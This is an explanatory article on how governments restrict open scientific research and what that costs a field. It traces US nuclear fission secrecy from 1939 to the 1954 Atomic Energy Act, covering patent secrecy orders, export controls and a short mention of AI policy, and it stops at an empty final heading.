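# Effects of nuclear secrecy and cryptography controls on open academic research

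## How governments restrict research, and what it can cost a field

Research secrecy means keeping scientific results out of open publication, usually because a government or the scientists themselves think an enemy could use them. In the United States, physicists began holding back results on nuclear fission in 1940, and in 1946 Congress put nearly all information on atomic energy under legal control. From the late 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, tried to gain some influence over academic cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes.

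Open research in physics and mathematics depends on publishing results so that others can check and build on them. Governments can interrupt this process in several ways, which differ widely in how severe they are and whom they restrict.

### The tools, from weakest to strongest

Voluntary withholding, which scientists impose on themselves, is the mildest restriction. According to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, physicists in 1940 made it bearable by letting authors keep the original date on a delayed paper, so that nobody lost credit for being first. But withholding binds only those who agree to it, so one group that refuses can undo the arrangement for everyone.

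Sponsors can restrict research through funding conditions, which bind the researchers who take the money. A sponsor may reserve the right to approve publications or limit which nationalities can join the team. American policy generally discourages such restrictions on basic science. A White House (1985) directive states that the products of fundamental research, meaning research that is ordinarily published and shared, should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security requires control over federally funded research at universities, the directive names classification as the mechanism, which in principle leaves little room for informal restrictions short of classification.

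In prepublication review, a government agency reads a paper before it is published and may ask for changes. Employees and contractors who have signed an agreement to submit their writing must do so. Review is voluntary for other researchers, such as the cryptographers who chose to submit papers to the NSA in the 1980s.

A secrecy order can bind inventors who have never worked for the government or taken its money. The Commissioner of Patents issues the order when a defense agency objects to the disclosure of an invention in a patent application. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, the agency's opinion that publication would be "detrimental to the national security" is enough. The order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. An inventor who discloses the invention can lose all claims against the government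 over it, and risks a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison.

Some secrecy orders leave inventors partly free to share their work. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types: one permits wide use of the technical data as long as nobody exports it unlawfully, another treats the contents like other classified material, and a general type covers the remaining cases. Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, lists 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, compared with 45 in 2020. None of the 2024 orders applied to private inventors, but 25 of the 2023 orders did. Most orders cover inventions the government had backed (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), so their direct effect on independent academic work looks small, at least by count.

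Export controls require a license to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the main system for civilian technology with military uses, and the State Department runs another for arms. Both apply to anyone who exports a controlled item. According to the Bureau's *Deemed Exports*, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident. Universities are among the typical users of deemed export licenses.

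An exemption protects most academic work from export controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules don't cover published information or fundamental research that researchers intend to publish. But researchers can lose the exemption by accepting limits. According to guidance from Berkeley Lab, a federally funded laboratory in California, a project loses its protection if a sponsor must approve publication or if the team has agreed to restrict members by citizenship. A minor-looking clause in a grant can therefore mean that researchers need a license for an ordinary conversation with a foreign student, if the technology they discuss is on the control list.

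Classification is a government decision to limit certain information to people cleared to receive it. An official with authority delegated from the president makes the decision, which binds the employees, contractors and others to whom the government gives access. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), an executive order, lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. They must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do, and they may not classify basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security". Declassification is a decision to let the public see the information.

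The ranking by force is a little rough here because classification usually restricts information more than a secrecy order does but applies to fewer people. Classification requires clearances and guarded storage, and it limits people to the information their jobs require. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, an official could not classify a theorem that a mathematician proved alone and without funding. But if the mathematician applied for a patent on a device that used the theorem, the government could impose a secrecy order.

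Born-secret law closes that gap for nuclear information. Congress imposed it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and it binds everyone, including private citizens with no government ties. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information on nuclear weapons, the production of fissile material and the use of that material to make energy. Such information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, without any official decision. Energy Department rules have softened this since 1998 by requiring the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to make the determination personally when the information comes from a private source. Quist points out that a person may lawfully think up Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. The government can ask a court for a prior restraint, which bans speech before it is published. It has done so over Restricted Data only once, in 1979.

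### What a restriction can cost

The simplest harm from restricting research is repeated work. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one laboratory spends two years on a result and a restriction keeps it from ten others. If five of them need the result badly enough to spend two years each deriving it again, they spend a combined 10 years on something already known, bringing the field's total to 12 years instead of 2.

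Some of those ten lab-years may not be wasted. If a rumor that the result exists halves the effort of finding it, the loss drops to five lab-years. If one of the five laboratories finds a mistake in the original, its repetition was a useful check. But the total leaves out delay, since all five laboratories reach their real starting point two years late. It also leaves out the five other laboratories that never derived the result and either took a worse route or dropped the problem. Their loss could easily be larger than the ten lab-years.

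Errors also last longer when fewer people can look for them. Even the Atomic Energy Act, the strictest of these laws, describes the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" as essential to scientific progress. Secrecy inside a project can do similar damage. The wartime bomb project limited each worker's knowledge to what the job required, a practice called compartmentalization. Quist reports that this significantly delayed progress in at least one instance and allegedly nearly caused an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant. The allegation is plausible, since the person who would have spotted the danger might not have been allowed to know what was in the next building.

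Restrictions may cause people to leave a field or never enter it. Young academics need publications to get hired, so they have reason to avoid a subject in which they may not be able to publish. Deemed export rules can also keep foreign students off particular projects. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the US government's legal tools, raises this as a concern for universities. These losses build slowly. If a student picks another subject this year, the field may have one fewer professor in fifteen years, and it also loses the students that professor would have taught.

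A chilling effect occurs when researchers avoid lawful work because the legal limits are unclear or the risk of breaking them is high. Secrecy orders can have this effect because the government has not released its current criteria for imposing them, as the Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted. An inventor who cannot find out what the criteria cover may avoid the subject altogether, and since no order is issued in such a case, there is no record of it.

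Restrictions can spill over into research or uses they were not aimed at, for example by delaying civilian uses of a technology. Before 1954, private companies could generally see Restricted Data only for defense work, so a firm interested in generating electricity from a reactor had little technical information to work from. It is harder to determine how much this delayed nuclear power.

Finally, a country that restricts research can fall behind others in the field. Its laws have little effect abroad, so foreign laboratories can continue the work, and researchers and firms can move there. If the country was ahead, it may lose the lead that made secrecy worthwhile.

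These harms overlap. A student who avoids cryptography for fear of the law is both an example of the chilling effect and a researcher lost to the field, so adding the two together counts the same student twice.

### Why the costs are hard to measure

Nobody can directly measure how much a restriction harmed a field, because nobody can observe how the field would have developed without it. Historians can compare a restricted field with a neighboring open one, but governments restrict subjects they think are important, and important subjects attract money and talent. A restricted field may therefore grow faster than its neighbor and still be smaller than it would have been in the open. Historians can also compare the years before and after a restriction, but interest might have faded anyway, or a war might have changed what researchers were working on.

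The second difficulty is that much of the record of what governments restrict is itself secret. The Patent Office releases the number of secrecy orders, but little about what they cover. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that the character of the inventions placed under orders in 2006 "could not be ascertained," and that concealing it was the purpose of the orders.

Inventors have won few claims for compensation over secrecy orders. This is weak evidence that the orders do little harm, because one would expect roughly as few successes if the harm were large. The law entitles an inventor to payment for the damage a secrecy order causes, and one couple won $63,000 from the Air Force. But Fischer and colleagues report that private inventors have rarely succeeded, because a secret invention has no market and so the inventor cannot show what sales the order prevented. Government lawyers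 have often argued that there is no evidence the idea would have earned anything.

Testimony about the effects of restrictions is also biased. Scientists who stayed in a restricted field can describe what it was like, and some had reasons to complain loudly. People who chose another field at the start of their careers rarely think of themselves as having been affected. It isn't clear whether testimony overstates or understates the harm overall.

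The damage a restriction does to research, however well measured, has to be weighed against the harm it prevents. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a report by a National Academies panel, considered both after suggestions that the United States should tighten controls on open science because the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from it. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a significant amount of American technology. According to the White House directive that followed, the panel also concluded that universities and open scientific communication accounted for only a minor part of that acquisition. If little was leaking through universities, restricting them could have prevented little harm, and even modest damage to research would have been hard to justify.

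In the invented example, the ten wasted lab-years are justified if the withheld result would have brought a hostile state a weapon a year sooner, but not if that state already had the result. Which case is likelier depends partly on how easily others can find the result. If five ordinary laboratories can each derive it in two lab-years, a determined government laboratory abroad can probably do so too, and the secret may hold for about two years. Easy rediscovery therefore means more repeated work and less benefit from secrecy. If nobody else can find the result, the protection lasts and no work is repeated, but the field loses whatever would have been built on it, and no one can count that loss. The benefit is no easier to observe, since a weapon that a rival failed to build because of a missing paper looks much like a weapon it never tried to build.

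Governments now face this question with machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which computer systems learn from data. In 2021 Fischer and colleagues thought the US government would have wanted to block few, if any, AI papers. By June 2026 a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, described advanced AI as a source of "new national security considerations". The order gives the government early access to some powerful models by voluntary agreement and, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), creates no mandatory licensing. It concerns finished models. Restricting the research behind them would be a much larger step in a field where researchers are used to posting new findings online almost immediately.

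## Physicists withhold fission results, 1939 to 1945

Nuclear fission was public knowledge before anyone tried to restrict it. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, and laboratories in other countries soon confirmed it. Physicists did not yet know whether a splitting nucleus releases new neutrons. If it releases enough of them, they split other nuclei in a chain reaction, which could drive a power plant or perhaps a bomb.

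### Szilard's campaign in 1939

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about chain reactions in 1933. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only among laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists showed little enthusiasm for the proposal, partly because the chain reactions he then had in mind would not have worked.

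On February 2, 1939, Szilard, who had no job at the time, wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, the leader of the French work on fission in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, and promised to cable if American physicists agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. Fermi had answered Szilard's first suggestion of secrecy with "Nuts!", and he did not bring it up in his letter. He did mention his own fission research, so Joliot knew he had a famous competitor. No cable came for weeks, and in mid-March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

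The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American journal, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to hold them. On March 31 Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré physicist, cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Authors would submit papers as usual to establish the date of discovery, but journals would delay printing while manuscripts circulated among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, went along with it, though he doubted it could work.

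Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had reported neutrons from uranium in February. But that report concerned the few neutrons that fission fragments give off some seconds later, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this, but Joliot answered that he would publish anyway. According to Weart, Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and feared losing priority, and with it the money for research on nuclear power. He also doubted that every laboratory would honor a pact that, as far as he knew, two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics community were promoting. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight.

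On April 22 the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart credits this paper with setting off official nuclear programs in Britain and Germany, but the claim is less certain for Germany. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, report that the German Army's weapons office began collecting fission papers after the March publication. They date the first official meeting of German experts to April 24, which leaves only two days for someone to read the April paper, write to a ministry and get a meeting called. If their date is right, the March paper probably mattered more, and it came out before Weisskopf sent his cable. In that case, even if Joliot had agreed to Weisskopf's request, it would have been too late to keep the German authorities from noticing.

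### Review before publication, 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but American journals kept publishing fission papers. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to act on secrecy. In April 1940, an admiral sitting in on a meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld his own paper, whose calculations suggested that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, which bore directly on whether anyone could build a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard proposed keeping the result secret, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to.

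In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper on uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which does not readily split. Turner predicted that it would absorb neutrons inside a reactor and change, in steps, into a new element that does split, now known as plutonium. Plutonium is attractive to bomb makers because ordinary chemistry can separate it from uranium, whereas uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily, is chemically identical to uranium-238 and very hard to extract. Turner agreed to delay publication, but on June 15 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process without seeing its connection to fission. Quist notes that the British government protested the publication through its embassy.

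Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these informal arrangements into a system. Through the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, he wrote to journal editors and asked them to send fission papers to his committee before printing them. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account that the US government released in August 1945, describes the procedure. Breit circulated papers that might be sensitive to the members of a uranium subcommittee and told the editors what the members decided. The members approved harmless papers for publication. Sensitive ones went only to a limited list of researchers, and Breit expected to publish them later with their original dates.

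The official account says the arrangement was very successful in preventing publication and emphasizes that it was purely voluntary. It adds that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, so hardly any papers reached the committee. The committee therefore probably held back few results, and the Americans who most needed them could usually get them. Some allies had less access to them. Weart notes that the French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to another reactor design, and the British followed them in thinking carbon an unlikely choice.

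### Whether the carbon secret slowed Germany

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones are much more likely to split uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of the metal. Neutrons lose speed by colliding with the moderator's nuclei, and the moderator must absorb very few of them, since each one absorbed is lost to the chain reaction. Ordinary water absorbs too many. The practical choices were heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon that industry already made in bulk.

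Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the effective target area of a nucleus, which for carbon they give in millibarns. To measure it, they placed a neutron source inside a mass of graphite and found the diffusion length *L*, roughly how far neutrons spread before something absorbs them. The absorption cross section is then

σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

where *N* is the number of atoms per unit volume and σₛ is the cross section for scattering, meaning collisions in which the neutron bounces off. Because *L* enters as a square, a measured length that is half as long means four times the absorption.

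In April 1940, Anderson and Fermi measured carbon's neutron absorption cross section as 3.0 millibarns. In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured it as 7.5, plus or minus 1. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8, and Bothe concluded that graphite would not work as a moderator. The German project turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it.

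The usual account is that Bothe made a mistake. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programs, gives his diffusion length as about 35 centimeters, compared with a correct value of about 50, which would roughly double the apparent absorption. On this account, American secrecy was valuable because Fermi's figure would have exposed the error. Quist writes only that German efforts "might have been significantly different" had the Germans seen the American result.

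Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that Bothe's graphite really was bad. They simulated his experiment with modern data and got 7.7 millibarns for the graphite as a whole. Bothe's measurement of 9.2 was about a fifth too high, but the American graphites came out between 4.1 and 5.5 on the same corrected basis. The difference was mostly due to boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Bothe had tried to allow for impurities by burning the graphite and testing the ash, but much of the boron escaped during burning. Fermi had the same problem with American graphite that month. His earlier figure of 3.0 was probably close to the modern 3.15 only by luck. Park and colleagues attribute it to errors in the experiment's design, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9.

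If Fermi's cross section for carbon had been published in 1940, a German physicist might have concluded that pure carbon was good enough and looked for an impurity. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found the boron without it in April 1941. When the German Army reviewed the project in February 1942, it acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite because it saw no practical way to make it purer. Low-boron graphite required very clean petroleum coke, a carbon residue made from oil, which Germany would still have lacked if the cross section had been published. Siemens, Germany's best graphite maker, had lost its American supply in January 1940, and German steelmakers badly needed any coke they could get. The American breakthrough came in the winter of 1941–42, when physicists learned of an exceptionally pure coke from an oil company in Pennsylvania.

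Popp and de Klerk think the German decision against carbon was not scientifically compelling and delayed the project by two years. They cite 1947 letters in which Siemens claimed it could have supplied purer graphite, and a 1980 analysis which found that a larger reactor would have worked even with Bothe's number. Park and colleagues reply that the heat treatment Siemens probably had in mind does not remove boron, and that the larger reactor would have been too big to be practical. Their argument is stronger, because wartime measurements and the modern simulation agree on the boron, while the Siemens claim is a recollection from after the war.

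The German project was tiny, regardless of who is right about graphite. Popp and de Klerk count fewer than a hundred staff and a total cost of about $2 million, a thousandth of what the United States spent. Hundreds of tonnes of captured Belgian uranium oxide reached Germany, but the researchers received none of it. By December 1941 the Army wanted its research office to concentrate on work that would produce results within about nine months, and it gave up the project in 1942. Popp and de Klerk believe the scientists deliberately avoided success, but this is hard to prove because the main evidence is that certain work was not done.

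The low priority may have been partly a result of slow progress. If graphite had looked promising in 1940, an early chain reaction might have brought in money and uranium. This is probably the best argument that withholding the carbon result mattered, but an episode from the spring of 1940 counts against it. The Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck borrowed 15 tonnes of frozen carbon dioxide to use as a moderator and asked for all the uranium available. By a recent calculation, he needed 12 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide, but his colleagues sent 185 kilograms. This was months before Bothe's measurement, when carbon was still considered a possible moderator, so it is doubtful that publishing Fermi's measurement would have changed much.

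The researcher Katja Grace reached a similar view in a case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), his efforts probably slowed the German project when averaged over the ways events might have gone. But they may have made little difference in practice, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

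Withholding Turner's paper achieved even less. The German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker worked out much of the same route to plutonium in the summer of 1940, and by July or August the McMillan and Abelson letter had reached Berlin and supplied the rest. The Germans knew about the route but did no work on it.

### A gap in the journals

Stopping publication can also alert a rival. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new work on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet program. Stalin authorized renewed nuclear research that September, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*.

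The letter may not have been decisive. A review of the historian David Holloway's account in *The New York Review of Books* calls its effect unclear. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's interest to spies, who reported on British and American work soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Breit's committee also caused only part of the gap in the journals, which would have published fewer papers anyway because most American physicists were busy with war work.

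### Compartmentalization

The wartime project added a stricter kind of secrecy by compartmentalizing its own staff. Many scientists blamed the Army for this, particularly General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program. Quist traces compartmentalization to the National Defense Research Committee, which was led mostly by civilian scientists and research administrators and took over uranium research in 1940, two years before the Army did. Its leaders apparently wanted to convince the military that academics could keep secrets. The committee's secretary later thought the rule had helped win that trust but had probably gone too far.

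Quist's account of the delay caused by compartmentalization relies heavily on Szilard's testimony to the Senate in December 1945. Szilard said that American scientists should have realized in the fall of 1940 that they could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb, but that compartmentalization kept them from combining what they knew. British scientists, who worked without such rules, reached the conclusion and told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard believed that without the delay the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. That seems to overstate the delay's effect, since a bomb also needed enormous factories, and Szilard had long resented the rules.

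More than one witness described a second example, the delay in adopting thermal diffusion, a method of enriching uranium. The Naval Research Laboratory was developing the method before 1942, and Groves knew about its pilot plant by December 1942, but the Manhattan Project did not adopt thermal diffusion until 1944. Apparently no one answered a Navy physicist's requests for information. According to Szilard, the idea was passed on only because at least two scientists broke the rules. An Army representative credited the resulting plant with shortening the war by a week.

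The near accident at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is weaker evidence. The Y-12 plant handled solutions of enriched uranium, which can start a chain reaction if too much collects in one place. The chemist Harold Urey told the Senate that the staff learned of the danger only because a scientist from Los Alamos, the bomb design laboratory, happened to visit. Quist calls the accident "alleged" because he received a private account in 1988 according to which the staff already knew of the hazard and had designed their equipment for it. The visitor recommended a wider safety margin, and later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe.

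Groves defended compartmentalization as a way of keeping scientists on task. He testified in 1954 that if he had let the project's leaders see everything, they would have been "frittering from one thing to another." In early 1940, Germany's Army also ordered the German project's research groups to keep results secret from one another, and Bothe apparently never heard directly about the boron that Hanle had found in the Siemens graphite.

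### Why withholding worked in 1940

Protecting authors' credit was not enough by itself to persuade physicists to withhold papers. Weisskopf's cable offered that protection in 1939, but Joliot still refused. By June 1940 German troops were pursuing a beaten French army. Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any procedure for withholding papers, but that the United States was now "essentially on a war basis."

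The field's small size also made secrecy easier. In March 1939 only the Paris and Columbia groups were running the key experiment on fission neutrons, and nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*. Breit could therefore set up national censorship in a few weeks by writing letters.

Credit mattered most to young physicists. Szilard had told the government's uranium committee that physicists who had not yet made a name should be compensated for giving up publication, and suggested paying them extra from a special fund. Breit's promise of eventual publication was cheaper, but a junior physicist could not show a withheld paper to a university that was hiring. The war made this easier to bear because it soon gave most physicists other work. It also got them used to secrecy, which Quist thinks is partly why the controls Congress imposed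 in 1946 seemed less strange to them than they would have before the war.

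## The Atomic Energy Act and nuclear science

After the war, American physicists wanted to publish again, but the War Department appeared intent on keeping strict control of their work. Enrico Fermi warned that without free research the United States would "lose its superiority in scientific pursuit." President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. The Act moved atomic energy from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, as many scientists had hoped, but gave them very little of the freedom to publish that they had asked for.

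### Why Congress stopped trying to separate science from technique

The first draft of the bill, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, was much less restrictive. According to a study by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, printed with the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the draft would have let basic scientific information circulate freely and allowed the Commission to restrict only "related technical information." Basic information included theory and "all results capable of accomplishment," while technical information meant the methods of accomplishing them. Presumably anyone could have published the fact that uranium-235 can be separated from ordinary uranium, but not the design of a plant that does it.

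The line between basic science and its practical use is hard to draw. The neutron absorption of carbon, which Fermi agreed to withhold in 1940, is a basic property of an element, but engineers also need it to choose a moderator. According to Quist, one witness told the senators that scientific knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion." Groves had testified that nobody could separate the peaceful development of atomic energy from its use in weapons.

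Events in early 1946 probably mattered at least as much as this difficulty. In January and February the public learned that Soviet spies had targeted atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, told McMahon's committee that the Espionage Act had gaps and did not stop private persons from passing on militarily valuable information they had discovered themselves. By April the committee had dropped the distinction between basic and technical information and renamed a section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information." Many members of the House wanted to go further, and the bill survived one motion to send it back to committee by only nine votes.

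Congress replaced the distinction with Restricted Data, a category that covered "all data" on weapons, fissile material and nuclear power. The Commission could release an item only if it determined that publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security." The definition made no exception for basic science, so Fermi's carbon measurement would probably have counted as Restricted Data.

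The senators did not expect the secrets to last. In their report on the bill, they described the secrets as largely those of nature and wrote that "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers the world over." They thought secrecy would give the country some temporary protection while it pressed ahead with research.

### Secret without a decision, whoever had the idea

Restricted Data was secret without any official decision. The hundreds of thousands of wartime documents that the Commission took over from the Army in January 1947 therefore stayed secret until someone found time to review them, even when no one thought they were dangerous.

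It is less clear whether Congress meant to cover ideas that private citizens had on their own. The words "all data" contain no exception. But in 1967 the New York City Bar Association's committee on atomic energy found nothing on the point in the reports and hearings on the Act. That finding is slightly overstated, since Patterson had complained about this gap in the Espionage Act. In 1947 the Attorney General told the Commission that there was "considerable indication" Congress had intended to reach private work, but he suggested adding a phrase such as "whatever the source or origin" to remove doubt. The Commission passed his letter to Congress, which did nothing.

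According to Hewlett, the Commission treated atomic information as "born classified" from the beginning, without using the term. For years it could avoid the question of private ideas, because companies that worked with Restricted Data did so under contracts or agreements that already bound them to secrecy. The question became harder to avoid in the early 1960s, when firms began researching gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. In 1964 the Commission's staff drafted a regulation stating for the first time that Restricted Data included information from people who had never worked on a government project.

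The draft regulation drew objections almost at once. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, thought Congress would have mentioned such a drastic power if it had meant to grant it. The bar association called the definition's broad wording "fragile support" for such a limit on private individuals and considered the regulation unconstitutional. The Commission's lawyers then tried narrower definitions, but other staff objected that these left loopholes. In 1969, after five years of redrafting, the Commission gave up and went back to negotiating contracts that paid companies nothing but gave the Commission a legal basis for controlling their results.

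For decades, the doctrine's reach over private ideas was mainly a claim by government lawyers that the Commission never managed to put into a regulation. But independent physicists could hardly ignore it, because if the lawyers were right, their own ideas could be Restricted Data. Disclosing Restricted Data could mean years in prison, and the Act allowed the death penalty for anyone who did so to harm the United States.

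### How scientists released the wartime research

The physicists Richard Tolman, an adviser to Groves, and Henry Smyth wrote the first release rules before the Act existed. The rules governed what Smyth's official account of the bomb project could include. One criterion favored releasing information that 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. This was a sensible test because it gives a rough idea of how long the information would stay secret anyway.

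In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a general policy on releasing information. Tolman recruited six other project scientists, including three Nobel laureates and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* lists the criteria this Tolman Committee adopted. Six of the eight reasons for releasing information were that it would advance science or technology, whether general, civilian nuclear or military nuclear. The other two were that people outside the project already knew most of it, and that they could easily get it by theory or minor experiments. The three reasons for keeping information secret were harm to military security, a weaker American position in international discussions, and damage to the government's patents.

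The committee sorted topics into three classes. It recommended immediately releasing basic science that had little direct bearing on bombs or on producing their materials. For information that was valuable to science or civilian power but also useful for weapons, the release date would depend on how likely war seemed. Information of immediate military use, such as the size of the bomb stockpile, would stay secret until the threat of atomic war had diminished.

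Its members did not believe that concealing science could make the country safer in the long term. They accepted that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that this would "weaken us disastrously for the future," perhaps twenty years later. They had a professional interest in publishing and offered no measurements to support this forecast, but several had run major parts of the project and so knew what the secrets were worth. Nobody can really test the forecast, because the government released most of the basic science long before the twenty years were up.

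Truman approved the policy, and in the spring of 1946 the Army began reviewing documents. Each document went first to the head of the organization responsible for it, then to a Responsible Reviewer, who was a scientist expert in the subject, and finally to a declassification officer. At first the Army blocked anything that the guide did not specifically list as releasable. It relented after several scientists objected that the guide was supposed to inform their judgment rather than replace it. In August the four most senior reviewers told Groves that "the facts of nature" could not stay classified for long, and that trying to keep them classified even for a year or two was bad for the country. The Army had released about 500 documents by the end of the year.

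The Atomic Energy Commission kept this system. In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed about 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000 of them, or at least 83%. Scientists had therefore been waiting to publish a good deal of harmless material. The 83% rate may not hold for nuclear secrets as a whole, because classification officers took up requests as they arose, and scientists had little reason to request the release of documents that were likely to be refused. The reviewers also saw at most about 0.6% of the wartime backlog that year, assuming it held at least 200,000 documents, the lowest figure that fits Hewlett's "hundreds of thousands."

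Later reviews covered whole groups of documents that the Commission had picked out. Their results, also from Quist, varied widely.

| Years | Documents under review | Number reviewed | Number declassified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–56 | Reports and memoranda of possible commercial use | 30,773 | 10,916 | 35% |
| 1957 | Technical documents and reports | 18,677 | 9,076 | 49% |
| 1958 | Papers held by former contractors | about 5,500 | about 4,500 | 82% |
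| 1971–78 | Mostly inactive files | about 2,782,000 | about 1,457,000 | 52% |

The choice of documents does not explain all of the variation, because the rules also changed between these reviews. But the rates range from 35% to 82%, so no single review is a good guide to how much secrecy was unnecessary.

For laboratory scientists, it probably mattered more that some research no longer needed review at all. In 1948 the Commission began letting laboratory directors release reports in certain fields on their own authority, using a *Guide to Unclassified Fields or Topics of Research* that listed areas unlikely to produce secrets. That August it opened all of mathematics and instrumentation, along with any physical or biological research that did not involve fission, weapons, or the properties of elements above atomic number 90. Open work on uranium (element 92), plutonium (element 94), or reactor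 development remained practically impossible.

In 1949, more than half of the technical papers published by the Commission's laboratories did not go through formal review. This figure covers only published papers, so it excludes work that stayed secret and work that scientists never wrote up because they expected a refusal. It does suggest that a backlog of documents was no longer holding up ordinary research at these laboratories. By 1952, the Commission also let outside researchers begin some projects openly even though the work might produce Restricted Data, but it did not guarantee that they could publish everything they found.

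In the mid-1990s the Energy Department, which had inherited the Commission's secrets, stated that the government had declassified all basic atomic science by 1953 and all information on civilian nuclear power by 1959. It estimated that about half of the information on uranium isotope separation had been declassified by 1989, and about half of that on weapon technology by 1993. This order of declassification is plausible and fits the Tolman Committee's priorities. The claim about basic science is harder to check, because the department could define whatever was still secret in 1953 as something other than basic science. In 1958 an engineering professor was still asking Congress to let the results of basic research be "born free," and research on controlled fusion had only just become public.

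### A looser test in 1954

By 1953 companies that hoped to build power reactors were pressing the government to let them see its research. James Beckerley, the Commission's director of classification, told Congress that the agency had been cautious because reactors can produce material for bombs and their fuel can propel military vessels. But he thought it was pointless to withhold information that other countries had developed and published themselves.

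The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the definition of Restricted Data almost unchanged, and such information was still born secret. The main change for science was the test for release. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission had to find that it could publish information "without adversely affecting" the common defense and security. Beckerley found this hard to conclude, since almost any technical paper might give some help to an adversary. The 1954 Act instead required that publication not cause "undue risk." Officials could now accept a small risk for a large benefit, which the old wording had not really allowed.

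A House version of the bill contained a stronger reform, under which Restricted Data would have lost its classification after three years unless the government specifically found that security required keeping it. Documents that officials neglected would therefore have become public. Congress left this provision out and instead told the Commission to keep Restricted Data under continuous review.

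The Commission still began releasing information faster. In April 1955 it started giving permits to companies seeking Restricted Data on civilian uses of atomic energy, and began the first of its large declassification reviews. By early 1957 it had declassified nearly all information on civilian reactors, including most of the chemistry of preparing and reprocessing their fuel.

### What the controls cost research

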